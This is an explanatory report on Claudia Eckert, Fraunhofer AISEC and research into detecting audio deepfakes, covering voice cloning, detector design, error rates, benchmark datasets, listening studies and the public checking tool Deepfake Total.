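# Claudia Eckert and Fraunhofer AISEC on deepfake detection and AI-generated disinformation

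## Who Claudia Eckert and Fraunhofer AISEC are, and how fake speech is made and detected

Claudia Eckert is a computer scientist, a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the president of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering. Until the end of September 2026, she also led the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security (AISEC) in Garching, just outside Munich. One department of the institute studies deepfakes, which are videos, images or audio made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Most of the department's published deepfake work is about audio. Its researchers clone voices, build software to distinguish the clones from real speech, and publish collections of recordings for other laboratories to use. Eckert and her colleagues have also warned the public about fraud and political manipulation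 using deepfakes.

### Eckert and her institute

Eckert's field is IT security. *Claudia Eckert*, a profile by the organisers of the Falling Walls science conference in Berlin, lists her areas as the security of systems and applications, the security of embedded systems (the small computers inside cars, machines and appliances), and methods that make systems more resilient to attack. The list does not include deepfakes. She told Akademie Aktuell, the magazine of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities, that absolute security does not exist, that any system people can use is also open to attack, and that the work is therefore mostly about containing attacks and reacting quickly (*Das ganze Innovations-Ökosystem braucht einen Ruck*, 2026). She was talking about computer networks and critical infrastructure, but her view also fits deepfake detectors well, since they all make mistakes.

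Her post at acatech is a policy role, since the academy advises the German government and the public on technology. According to TUM's *Claudia Eckert becomes President of the National Academy of Science and Engineering* (2025), acatech's executive board elected her unanimously for a term beginning on 1 July 2025. Her many other seats have included the Bavarian AI Council and the supervisory board of Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that makes German identity documents, according to acatech's *Presidents and Management Board*, which predates her departure from AISEC.

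Eckert founded AISEC in 2009 as a project group of an older institute, Fraunhofer SIT, and it became a separate institute in December 2013. Fraunhofer AISEC says it now has around 260 staff, with branches in Berlin and Weiden. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Unsere Mission*, part of its annual report for 2024, lists seven research departments, from hardware security to cloud services, and a research volume of €20.77 million. The parent organisation, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, runs 75 institutes for applied research, and €3.1 billion of its €3.6 billion annual budget comes from contract research. AISEC's deepfake team also works for customers. It offers companies and public bodies help with detection and tests their security systems with fakes of its own, so the institute has a commercial interest when its website praises what detectors can do.

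Fraunhofer AISEC's *Cognitive Security Technologies* describes the work of the department of the same name. Its staff use AI for security tasks such as spotting fraud, and they also attack AI systems to find their weak points. Deepfake detection involves both kinds of work, since a detector is a security tool and also a model that an attacker can try to fool.

Nicolas Müller is the first author of most of the deepfake papers on the department's publication list, usually with Konstantin Böttinger, Philip Sperl and a changing group of co-authors from elsewhere. Eckert co-wrote none of them, but she has worked on related questions. In 2015 she co-wrote two papers on how an attacker can corrupt a learning system by tampering with its training data. Müller's CV lists her as the supervisor of his doctorate, which he finished in 2022 with a thesis on the integrity and correctness of machine learning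 data. It also lists a part-time job, since November 2024, consulting on audio deepfake detection for the San Francisco company Resemble AI.

Müller and his co-authors produced the laboratory findings, and Eckert spoke about the subject as head of the institute. She no longer has that role. In October 2026, Fraunhofer AISEC announced in its *Press Releases* that Franziska Boenisch had become director on 1 October and that Georg Sigl, a director since 2010, was taking over as managing director.

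### How software copies a voice

There are two main ways to fake a voice. Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into speech and can do so in a copied voice. Voice conversion takes a recording of someone else talking and changes the voice but keeps the words. A forger can also combine the two by feeding TTS output into a converter, as Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang (2024) point out in their survey *Audio Anti-Spoofing Detection*. Researchers call the result of any of these methods spoofed speech when it is meant to pass as a real person's voice. Here, "spoofed speech" and "audio deepfake" mean the same thing.

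In a typical neural TTS system, one network reads the text and predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each pitch range carries at each moment. A second network, the vocoder, turns that chart into a sound wave. This was long the hard step, because digital speech consists of at least 16,000 numbers per second and listeners notice when they do not fit together. A voice converter usually also ends with a vocoder, but it takes the words and much of the timing from a human speaker. The forger can therefore control the delivery and, if the conversion is fast enough, use the fake voice in a live call.

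A forger can fake just a few words of a real recording. Li and colleagues describe datasets of such partly synthetic recordings. In one, the replaced words are times or the names of people, places and organisations, so a very short edit can change what the speaker appears to have claimed.

Dittmar and Lukashevich (2026), in slides for a symposium on AI and audio, divide the history of speech synthesis into generations. Rule-based synthesis goes back to the 1940s. From the 1980s to the 2000s, engineers joined snippets of recorded speech. Statistical models came next, followed by neural networks from 2016 to 2023. Since 2023, systems have been built on language models and diffusion, the techniques behind today's text and image generators. They write that current systems can fool human listeners, clone real voices, and match stress and emotion to the content of the text.

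Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes*, an undated introduction on the institute's website, says that cloning a victim's voice requires around 30 minutes of audio or video. That figure is old. It goes with Tacotron, a TTS system from 2017, and Wav2Lip, a 2020 program that fits lip movements to speech, both of which belong to the previous generation of programs. The same introduction describes a clone that AISEC's team made from a ten-minute recording of a public speech and that got past an insurer's voice login. In an article for the research magazine ERCIM News, Müller says that "just a few seconds" of reference recording are enough. This is the better figure for today, and it fits the "instant voice cloning" that Dittmar and Lukashevich count among the normal abilities of current systems.

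Cloning a voice takes less recorded speech than it used to because the training has changed. Developers used to train or retrain a model on the target's own speech, which took a lot of it. A newer system has already learned from many speakers how voices differ, so it needs only a short clip to copy a new one. More speech still tends to give a better copy. The need for half an hour of speech protected most people who do not speak in public, but the few seconds now needed can come from a voicemail greeting or a holiday video.

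### From waveform to verdict

A detector is a trained model that scores how likely a recording is to be fake. It starts from the waveform, the recording as a raw sequence of numbers. Differences between real and fake speech are hard to find in that form, so most detectors first convert the waveform into features that make those differences clearer.

The older kind of feature is the spectrogram or some compressed version of it. Software cuts the recording into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures the energy in each frequency band, and the slices side by side form a picture of the sound. *AI Got Your Tongue* (2025) compared real clips with clips from several TTS and voice conversion programs and found differences in both the waveform and the spectrum. The differences were clearest in two standard compressed spectrograms, MFCC and LFCC, and varied a good deal between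 programs. Clips from a converter called RVC came closest to real speech, while those from another converter, kNN-VC, stood out clearly, so converted speech is not always harder to detect than TTS.

Many newer detectors instead take their features from a pretrained speech model, a large network trained on huge amounts of ordinary speech, for instance by predicting hidden parts of a recording. Through this training, the network develops an internal representation of how speech sounds. The detector's builders feed a clip into the network and use its representation of the clip as their features. They may not need the whole network. In an April 2026 report, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) found that four to six layers of a small speech model were enough, which cut the number of parameters by at least half.

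The classifier, usually a smaller neural network, then reduces the features to a single score. It learns from clips labeled "real" or "fake". After each batch, the training software measures how far the scores were from the labels and adjusts the network slightly to bring them closer. Some detectors, called end-to-end, train the feature step and the classifier together, directly from the waveform. Developers often also add noise or compression to the training clips so that the network does not depend on studio-quality audio.

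The network learns to use whatever separates the real training clips from the fake ones, because nobody specifies what a fake sounds like. This causes much of the later trouble. Fraunhofer AISEC's *How to build suitable datasets for successful detection of audio deepfakes*, a blog post by Müller, warns that a detector trained on only a few TTS systems will recognise only the peculiarities of those systems. He recommends more varied training data, which is why AISEC built MLAAD, its multilingual collection of synthetic speech. Fraunhofer IDMT's *PADSE* argues that the search for general traces of synthesis is reaching its limits as generators improve, and the project is instead developing a detector built around particular people, such as politicians whose voices are easy to obtain.

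In the last step, the software raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real recordings as fake. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the clip is fake unless someone has checked the scores against known cases and adjusted them so they can be read as probabilities.

### The equal error rate

Because the threshold is a matter of choice, researchers need a way to compare detectors that does not depend on it. Their usual measure is the equal error rate (EER). They move the threshold until the detector wrongly flags real recordings as often as it misses fakes, and report the error rate at that point. Lower is better. If higher scores mean "more likely fake" and *t* is the threshold, the condition is:

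share of real clips with a score of *t* or more = share of fake clips with a score below *t*

Suppose a laboratory tests a detector on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake clips. At one threshold, it flags 50 of the real clips and misses 50 of the fakes. Both error rates are 5%, so the EER is 5%. At a higher threshold, it might flag only 20 real clips but miss 110 fakes. That setting could be better for a newsroom that is most worried about calling a real recording fake, but the detector's EER would still be 5%. Random guessing would give an EER of 50%.

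The advantage over plain accuracy is clearest on lopsided test sets. Li and colleagues count 14,869 real clips and 519,059 fakes in one of the standard sets. Software that called every clip fake would be useless, yet it would be right 97% of the time on that set.

The EER can mislead when people read it as a forecast. If a bank received 100,000 calls, 100 of them with a cloned voice, and ran the 5% detector on all of them, it would catch 95 of the fakes but also flag 4,995 honest callers, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. The laboratory also finds the equal-error threshold after the test, using the correct labels, whereas the bank has to choose a threshold in advance and hope that its callers resemble the test clips.

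### ASVspoof, the shared test

An EER means little without the name of the test set, because a low error rate may reflect easy fakes rather than a good detector. Most of the field has used test sets from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions with editions in 2015, 2019 and 2021, among others. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, the technology behind voice logins, which the organisers originally wanted to protect. They give every team the same labelled training clips, the same separate evaluation set and the same measure. The teams' error rates can therefore be compared, which would not be possible if each laboratory tested on its own recordings.

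The organisers also tried to make the test reflect the arms race between speech generators and detectors. In the main 2019 set, the evaluation clips come from 13 synthesis methods that do not appear in the training material, so a detector cannot pass by memorising the faults of the generators in the training data. But all the recordings in that set are free of background noise and telephone distortion. For 2021 the organisers sent clips through real telephone systems, and in a second track, with more than 100 spoofing methods, they compressed the clips as media files are compressed. Teams usually still trained on the 2019 material. The effect on error rates was large. In the survey by Li and colleagues, one compact detector has an EER of 1.06% on the 2019 set and 6.92% on the 2021 telephone set, and another's rises from 1.77% to 6.43%.

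Even the 2021 telephone set has no added background noise, and the organisers assembled it from research databases. Recordings from the internet are messier, and nobody knows which software made the fakes among them. On In-the-Wild, AISEC's collection of real and faked recordings of public figures, DFKI reports an EER of 43.01% for AASIST, a widely used end-to-end detector. Features from a pretrained speech model lowered the rate to 20.08%, which still means misclassifying about one in five real clips and one in five fakes.

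## Laboratory tests of speech detectors and the datasets behind them

From 2021 onwards, Nicolas Müller and his co-authors ran experiments to find out why detectors that do well on ASVspoof often fail on recordings from the internet. Detection has improved a great deal since then, so the early error rates are out of date, but the same weaknesses keep appearing in newer tests.

### What the detectors had learned

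While training their own detectors, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021, *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*) noticed that the real clips in the 2019 ASVspoof dataset began and ended with much longer silences than many of the fakes. Text-to-speech software usually produces no silence at either end because its developers cut the silences out of its training material. A network could therefore classify many of the clips by the length of the silences without learning anything about synthetic speech.

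To test how useful this clue was on its own, the team gave a small network only the length of each clip's opening silence. It reached an EER of 15.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Full-sized detectors did worse without the silence. The EER of RawNet2, an official baseline in the 2021 competition, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when the team trimmed the silence during training. For another network, trained with the silences and tested without them, the EER rose from about 7% to 35%.

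The detectors may have used more than the length of the pause. Silence in a real recording contains faint noise from the room and the microphone, which a speech generator may copy badly. Müller and colleagues accept that noise as a fair clue, and trimming the silence removes it too. The network that went to 35% was also tested on a kind of clip that was absent from its training data. But neither point can easily explain the single-number experiment, which also worked on the 2021 sets, with EERs of 17% and 20%, so some of the progress on ASVspoof came from exploiting a quirk of the dataset.

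The next step was to test detectors on recordings from other sources. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), Müller, Czempin and colleagues rebuilt twelve published designs, whose reported scores were hard to compare because each team had chosen its own features, clip lengths and settings. They trained all twelve on ASVspoof 2019 under the same conditions, three times per configuration. The choice of features had a large effect, and replacing one common kind of spectrogram with another reduced the error rate by 37% on average.

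For the outside test, they built the In-the-Wild dataset. They took 219 publicly available video and audio files that their makers openly advertised as deepfakes, such as Donald Trump reading Star Wars, and cut them into short clips. For each speaker, they looked for real podcasts and speeches with similar background noise, emotion and style. The dataset contains 17.2 hours of fake and 20.7 hours of real speech from 58 English-speaking politicians and celebrities.

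With full-length clips, the average EER across the designs and features rose from about 10% on ASVspoof to 60% on In-the-Wild. The detector that did best on ASVspoof went from 1.2% to 37%, and no configuration got below 33.9% on In-the-Wild. An EER above 50% is worse than guessing and means that the detector tended to give real clips higher fake scores than fake ones. Adding the rest of the ASVspoof 2019 data to the training set barely helped.

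In the same experiment, cutting clips to four seconds nearly doubled the average error on ASVspoof. Müller and colleagues concluded that detectors need the whole clip. The silence problem may also have contributed, since a random four-second slice often misses the opening pause.

In-the-Wild was a much better test than ASVspoof alone, but it is also biased. Its fakes were posted around 2022 by people who admitted to making them, and many are jokes. Someone trying to swindle a company or damage a candidate doesn't label the recording as fake, so the dataset doesn't represent those attacks.

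### Harder fakes or different fakes

There were two possible reasons for the collapse. The fakes on the internet might have been better, with fewer traces for any detector to find, or they might have been no better but carried different traces from those in the training data. In *Harder or Different?*, Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024) separated the two explanations by training a second detector on the new dataset. If the second detector does well, the new fakes are not especially hard to detect, and the old detector had learned the wrong clues.

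Let E(A→B) be the EER of a detector trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. Written so that extra errors count as positive, the performance gap is E(A→B) − E(A→A), and it splits like this:

gap = [E(B→B) − E(A→A)] + [E(A→B) − E(B→B)]

The left bracket is "hardness", the extra errors on B even when the detector has trained on B. The right bracket is "difference", the price of having trained on A instead. The team used 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, and this time they trimmed the silences. With ASVspoof 2019 as A and In-the-Wild as B, they got these results, in percentage points:

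| Detector | Gap | Hardness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 78.2 | −1.5 | 79.7 |
| RawNet2 | 40.6 | −6.4 | 47.0 |
| SSL W2V2 (pretrained speech model) | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |
| WhisperDF (pretrained speech model) | 31.4 | −0.5 | 31.9 |

Essentially the whole gap comes from differences between the training and test data. After training on matching data, RawNet2 even made fewer errors on In-the-Wild than on ASVspoof. On the 2021 ASVspoof set, which has many new spoofing methods, the gap was 14 to 27 points, and nearly all of it again came from such differences.

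The team also cut the ASVspoof clips to a quarter of a second, a test in which the answer should have been hardness. As expected, hardness made up 30.4 of the 33.4 points for RawNet2. For WhisperDF it made up only 8.4 of 25.1, so the split is informative but imperfect.

A low hardness score could also mean that a dataset has a giveaway of its own, which lets a detector tell real from fake within that dataset however good the fakes are. Fakes collected by 2022 cannot show whether the fakes of 2026 are harder to detect. Müller and colleagues concluded that bigger networks alone might not solve the problem, but later results on In-the-Wild show that this was partly wrong.

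### MLAAD and the case for variety

If detectors fail because fakes differ, they should be trained on many kinds of fakes. Under the motto "garbage in, garbage out", Fraunhofer AISEC recommends building datasets with fakes from many generators. It also recommends including many languages, because a detector trained only on English cannot reliably detect fakes in other languages. MLAAD has also been used to train the detector behind AISEC's public checking tool.

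Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2024) build *MLAAD* from M-AILABS, a collection of real speech from audiobooks, speeches and interviews in eight languages. For each combination of language and text-to-speech model, they pick 1,000 clips at random and have the model speak the same text, with a real clip as the voice sample if it can use one. For languages outside the original eight, they first machine-translate the English texts. The first version, from January 2024, had 21 models, 22 languages and 63 hours of fake speech. Version 11, released on 1 September 2026, has 205 models, 54 languages and 1,153.6 hours, including voices from commercial suppliers such as ElevenLabs and OpenAI. About a quarter of the fake speech is in English, while an hour and a half is in Hausa.

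M-AILABS has real speech in only eight languages, so MLAAD's fakes in the other 46 have no real counterpart. A detector trained on only these two collections could label speech as fake simply because it is in Japanese. To avoid this, developers need real speech from other sources.

The published test of MLAAD as training data provides weaker evidence than its summary suggests. Müller and colleagues trained three detectors on each of four datasets and measured their accuracy on eight test sets, leaving out tests on a detector's own training set. ASVspoof 2019 and MLAAD each gave the best results on four test sets, which the paper presents as a sign that they complement each other. But on two of MLAAD's four, the ASVspoof-trained detectors were not compared, because the test set was ASVspoof 2019 itself or a close relative. The other two contain only fakes, so a detector that called everything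 fake would score 100%. On the three test sets with both real and fake audio where the two were compared, ASVspoof training gave higher accuracy each time. On In-the-Wild, the best accuracy was 79.7% with ASVspoof and 68.0% with MLAAD.

These results all concern version 1 of MLAAD, which had about a tenth as many models as the current version. The team expects later versions to do much better, which is plausible, but it has not repeated the comparison with them. The MLAAD paper also leaves the question of how well MLAAD-trained detectors work across languages to future work.

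Training on varied fakes may not be enough either. *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026) compared training data with varied generators against training data with varied real speech. On In-the-Wild, the detector trained on varied generators made most of its errors on real clips, while the one trained on varied real speech mostly missed fakes. AISEC's advice focuses on generators and languages, but the real recordings in a balanced dataset seem to need the same care.

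### Re-recorded fakes

In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) studied how playing a fake through a loudspeaker and re-recording it with a microphone affects detection. They re-recorded equal numbers of real and fake clips in six languages, using 109 combinations of equipment and fakes from four TTS models, and published the 132.5 hours of audio as the ReplayDF dataset.

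All six public detectors tested did worse on the re-recordings. The researchers then retrained the best design on several datasets. Its strongest version had an EER of 4.7% on the original clips and 18.2% on the re-recorded ones, and its accuracy fell from 94.7% to 77.7%. Almost all the errors were missed fakes. The detector still recognised about 98% of the real clips, but its detection rate for each of the four TTS models fell by roughly 30 to 40 points. Adding noise to the original clips had little effect, so poor sound alone does not explain the loss. More likely, re-recording removes some of the fine traces that the detector depends on.

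The team retrained on clips processed to sound as if they had passed through the same rooms and equipment. This lowered the EER on re-recorded clips to about 11%, undoing roughly half of the increase that re-recording had caused. The test favored the defender, who had measurements from the setups used in the attack, which a bank or a newsroom would not have.

In the paper, Müller and colleagues also criticize AISEC's own earlier dataset, In-the-Wild. They write that noise differs between the real and fake clips in both In-the-Wild and ASVspoof 2019, so a detector trained on either can learn to treat bad sound as a sign of forgery. Such a detector flags everything in ReplayDF as fake, including real speech. The difference in noise also casts some doubt on the 2024 result that In-the-Wild is easy for a detector trained on it, since the detector may have relied partly on sound quality.

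### A solved problem or a worn-out test

The best EER on In-the-Wild was 33.9% in 2022. In November 2025, Schäfer and Neu reported 0.73% in *Real-World Audio Deepfake Detection Using SSL-Based Speech Models and Diverse Training Data*. Schäfer works at Fraunhofer SIT, the institute from which AISEC grew. They tested combinations of six pretrained speech models, four classifiers and nine mixtures of training data, and the best combination used a speech model with two billion parameters. If they chose it by its score on In-the-Wild, the 0.73% makes it look slightly better than it is. The low error rate is not due to chance, though, since *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports an EER of 1.20% for a system built on a model of the same size.

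Larger pretrained models clearly helped, so the 2024 doubts about size need correcting. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) trained two sizes of the same speech model on ASVspoof 2019 alone. The version with 300 million parameters had an EER of 13.4% on In-the-Wild, and the one with a billion had 4.8%. Better features can also reduce errors substantially without new training data. In *RUBIN*, the DFKI team of Das, El Kheir and Polzehl (2026) also trained on ASVspoof 2019 and reached 6.03% by combining a pretrained model with several kinds of spectral features.

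Even on In-the-Wild, choosing a threshold in advance can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. The final model from Lopez and colleagues had an EER of 3.19%, but its accuracy at a fixed threshold was only 90.3%, which means about three times as many errors from the same scores.

Newer recordings are the more serious problem. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or sent to the checking service TrueMedia.org during 2024. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real clip, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Three open-source audio detectors that had scored 0.99 or more on ASVspoof 2019 scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on the new recordings, an average drop of 48%. Further training on part of the new data raised their accuracy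 to between 82% and 86%, and the best commercial audio detector reached 89%. Even after the extra training, background music lowered accuracy by 18 points.

These results have two limitations. The three open-source detectors were older designs, well behind the best systems of 2025, and the labels partly depended on detectors. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this probably raised the commercial detectors' scores.

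A closer test of In-the-Wild's value came in March 2026. Li, Xue and colleagues, in *ML-ITW*, gathered 28.4 hours of real and fake speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven platforms including TikTok, X and YouTube. They trained one design, a pretrained speech model with 300 million parameters plus a classifier, on different datasets and compared the EERs (in percent):

| Training data | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | ML-ITW |
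|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15 | 7.25 | 49.40 |
| Codecfake | 1.99 | 5.06 | 35.89 |
| SpeechFake | 10.55 | 2.62 | 32.92 |
| SpoofCeleb | 20.79 | 3.59 | 27.65 |

Training data makes a large difference, as AISEC argues, but a detector with an EER below 4% on In-the-Wild still got more than a quarter of the newer clips wrong. Unfamiliar languages are only part of the reason, since another detector with an EER of 5% on In-the-Wild had an EER of 45% on the English clips in ML-ITW. Li, Xue and colleagues point to newer generators and to the way platforms compress and re-encode audio.

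Their figures also need some caution. They labelled some clips as fake because the content was clearly out of character for the speaker, and although they checked these against reliable sources, a few labels may be wrong. They report an EER of 47.9% for the XLSR+SLS detector on In-the-Wild, while *DetectZoo* reports 12.8%, so the details of a setup can change the result a lot. They also did not test Schäfer and Neu's system, whose much larger speech model might perform better.

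Still, the 0.73% looks much more like the result of developers tuning detectors to a familiar test than a sign that detection is solved. In-the-Wild has been public since 2022, so developers have had years to find out what works on it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) calls this general problem "benchmark overfitting". Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *AUDDT*, already count In-the-Wild and the early versions of MLAAD among the datasets where scores are levelling off near the top. They tested one widely used detector, trained on ASVspoof 2019, on 31 datasets. Its accuracy was above 90% on the standard ASVspoof sets, 42% on a set made with newer generation methods and 26% on a Japanese one. It also flagged 82% of real recordings that had passed through speech-enhancement software. This is a practical concern because video calls routinely clean up the sound.

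One remedy is to score detectors against private labels, as the company Podonos does on its leaderboard. In November 2026, a vendor announced that it had placed first there, in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Private labels make it harder to tune a detector to the test, but they don't guarantee that the clips resemble what a bank or a newsroom will receive.

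In June 2026, Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues audited 39 datasets, including In-the-Wild and MLAAD, in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*. They found that many take their real speech from the same few collections. A detector may therefore do well on a supposedly new dataset because it has already learned the sound of the underlying recordings. The audit mapped these connections but couldn't measure how much they inflate the scores, because many datasets don't document which recordings they used. This concern applies less to In-the-Wild, whose clips come from social media and video platforms.

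Only 19 of the 39 datasets report how many women and men they contain, and AISEC's In-the-Wild and MLAAD are not among them. Researchers would have to add gender labels themselves to test on either dataset whether a detector works equally well for women's and men's voices. The software used to make In-the-Wild's fakes is also unknown, so when a detector misses one, nobody can tell which generator produced it.

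## Tests with listeners, a voice login and a public checking tool

AISEC has twice compared human players with a detector, using an online game in which both judge the same clips. A detector that gets one clip in five wrong may still be useful if people do worse.

### The listening game of 2021

The first study, *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021), analysed 14,912 rounds of a game played by 472 people, each of whom played at least ten rounds. In each round, the player listened to one clip as often as they liked and called it real or fake. They then saw the correct answer and the detector's classification. Half the clips were real. The fakes came from the 13 synthesis methods in the evaluation part of ASVspoof 2019, and the game more often used the methods that fooled the most players.

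The outcome depended on the detector. A fairly simple network that could use the difference in pauses between real and fake clips in that dataset scored 95%, against 80% for the players. The team cut the silences from the clips for the other detector, RawNet2, which did about as well as the players. Its accuracy differed from theirs by ten percentage points on average across the types of clip, and the players did clearly better on one synthesis method.

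People and the detector also did poorly on similar fakes. Both were only about 50–60% accurate, close to guessing, on fakes from two advanced text-to-speech systems, but both recognised fakes made with three other methods more than 95% of the time. A person double-checking the detector is therefore likely to be weak on the same clips.

Among people who played at least 20 rounds, accuracy rose with practice from 67% in the first ten to 80% and then stayed there. Native English speakers did slightly better than others. Accuracy fell with age, which Müller and colleagues attributed to either younger people's greater exposure to digital media or high-frequency hearing loss. IT knowledge made no difference.

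The gain from practice may not carry over to other fakes. Players repeatedly heard fakes made with the same 13 methods and learned the answer each time, so they may have picked up the quirks of those methods, much as a detector does.

### Are the detectors better than people?

Fraunhofer AISEC says on its website that its methods are "significantly more accurate than humans" and that people cannot match them even with practice. The 2021 study, available for download on the same page, supports this claim only for the detector with the silence clue. Müller made a similar claim in a Fraunhofer magazine article that save.ch reprinted as *When you call* (2025). He said that people catch about two thirds of fakes without training and up to 80% with practice, while the AI's success rate is "well over 95%, depending on the level of difficulty". The article does not mention that people and machine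 performed about equally well without the silence clue.

Better support for the claim came in May 2026, when Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated the game with many more people and newer fakes. They compare the two rounds like this:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Synthesis systems | 13 | 138 |
| Players' accuracy on fake clips | 72.9% | 71.2% |
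| Players' accuracy on real clips | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Detector's accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

The 2021 column does not fit the original paper well. Its 95.5% looks like the score of the detector that could use the silences, so the machine's apparently stable accuracy means little. The players' figures are also lower than the original paper's 80%, which matches the level they reached after practice.

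The 94.5% for 2026 is more informative. This detector uses a pretrained speech model, and it beat the players by more than 25 points overall. But it may have trained on some of the generators that produced the game's fakes. Most of those fakes came from MLAAD and a newer ASVspoof set, and Müller and Choong describe the detector's training data only as "a mix of public and internal data". Its accuracy was lowest, at 83.7%, on fakes from systems built on language models, which are now very common. The players managed 65.9% on those. AISEC's claim therefore holds for clips like the ones in the game, but the detector might not keep its lead on recordings from unfamiliar sources, where detectors often do much worse.

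Müller and Choong instead conclude mainly that people have become more suspicious of real speech. Players in 2026 rejected more than a third of the real clips. But part of the 8.6-point drop since 2021 could come from differences between the two games rather than from a loss of trust. The real clips in the first game were clean recordings from ASVspoof 2019, whereas some of those in the second came from In-the-Wild, and players may have taken background noise or compression for signs of forgery. Players in 2026 also had less practice, averaging about 20 rounds each against 32 in 2021.

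Players' overall accuracy on fakes was nearly constant, but it varied widely by the source of the fakes. They recognised 85.9% of the fakes from the newer ASVspoof set but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which anyone can buy.

Some of the 2021 findings did not reappear. Native speakers had no significant advantage, and age made no meaningful difference, though the analysis covers only players aged 18 to 49 and so can't show whether elderly people are easier to fool. People who rated themselves IT experts scored about four points higher than everyone else. Practice still helped, but less than in 2021, with accuracy at 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. The smaller gain would make sense if the 2021 players had mainly learned the quirks of 13 methods, because the quirks of 138 are much harder to learn.

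Other listening studies give similar or lower figures. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* describes a large online experiment in English and Mandarin in which people spotted about 73% of fakes. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Müller and Choong cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies that found 62% accuracy on audio.

None of these numbers measures how often people would fall for a fake phone call. As *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out, most listening studies use short clips of neutral or scripted sentences without context. AISEC's players knew they were listening for fakes, could replay each clip and were under no pressure. Someone who answers the phone has none of these advantages, but they can ask the caller a question or hang up and ring back.

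### A cloned voice at an insurer

AISEC also used the voice clone mentioned earlier, made from a ten-minute public speech, in a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses. The institute says the clone deceived the voice ID system of a major German insurance company and gave the team access to the speaker's customer account.

One success is enough to prove that someone could defeat this login using public material, without tricking the target into saying anything. People who speak in public therefore have good reason not to rely on voice alone.

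The test cannot show how often such an attack works. Fraunhofer AISEC does not give the number of attempts, the name of the insurer or the date, and links to no report. It is also unclear whether the insurer used a deepfake detector, or what else a caller needed to know to reach the account. The cloning software described on the same page is old, so the test may be too, and both voice clones and voice logins have changed since then.

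A voice ID system is vulnerable to this attack because it checks whether the caller sounds like the customer, and a good clone does. The usual remedy is a detector that checks whether the voice is synthetic before the login compares it with the customer's. For a large company, though, even a good detector causes a new problem.

### When fakes are rare

In the imaginary bank used earlier to explain the equal error rate, 100 of 100,000 calls came from cloned voices, and the detector misjudged 5% of both real and cloned voices. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, were correct. The example doesn't estimate how common fraud is, but its 5% error rate is close to that of AISEC's detector in the 2026 game.

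The detector has not become worse than it was in the laboratory. Real calls are simply so numerous that 5% of them far outnumber all the fakes. If the share of fakes goes up and nothing else changes, the same detector looks much better:

| Fakes among 100,000 recordings | Fakes caught | Real recordings flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
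| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

The last row is like a laboratory test or the listening game, where half the clips are fake. The first row is closer to what a bank might face. If the bank wanted half of its alarms to be right while still catching 95 fakes, it would need a detector that flagged fewer than one real call in a thousand.

Such a detector could still help if the bank responded to an alarm with another check instead of a refusal. The bank would have to ask only 5,090 of the 100,000 callers for further proof of identity, and it would still catch 95 of the 100 fakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the extra checks and a successful fraud would cost.

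Leaving the job to the staff would be worse. If they judged voices as the 2026 players did, they would catch about 71 of the fakes and suspect almost 36,000 honest callers. In practice, staff would probably suspect far fewer people, because they don't expect half their callers to be fake, but they would then miss more of the fakes.

### Deepfake Total

AISEC's public checking tool, Deepfake Total, is for people who already have a reason to doubt a recording. Fakes should therefore be much more common among its uploads than among a bank's calls, so its alarms should be more likely to be correct. Nobody has published what share of the uploads are fake.

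The site is free and needs no login. A user uploads an audio file or pastes a link to a video. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Total*, a short description of the site, several detection models each return a score from 0 (authentic) to 100 (fake). Using several models can reveal disagreement between them, but the user still has to decide how to interpret conflicting scores.

Fraunhofer AISEC demonstrates the tool with a fake recording in which Keir Starmer, the former British prime minister, appears to say that he does not care about his constituents and is deceiving them. The clip had 1.4 million views on X, according to save.ch. Deepfake Total puts it in the red part of its scale, a result Fraunhofer AISEC attributes partly to MLAAD.

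The example shows how the site works, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because AISEC chose the clip and knew it was fake. A fairer demonstration would include genuine recordings of Starmer with similar sound quality, since a detector that flagged everything would also have classified this clip correctly.

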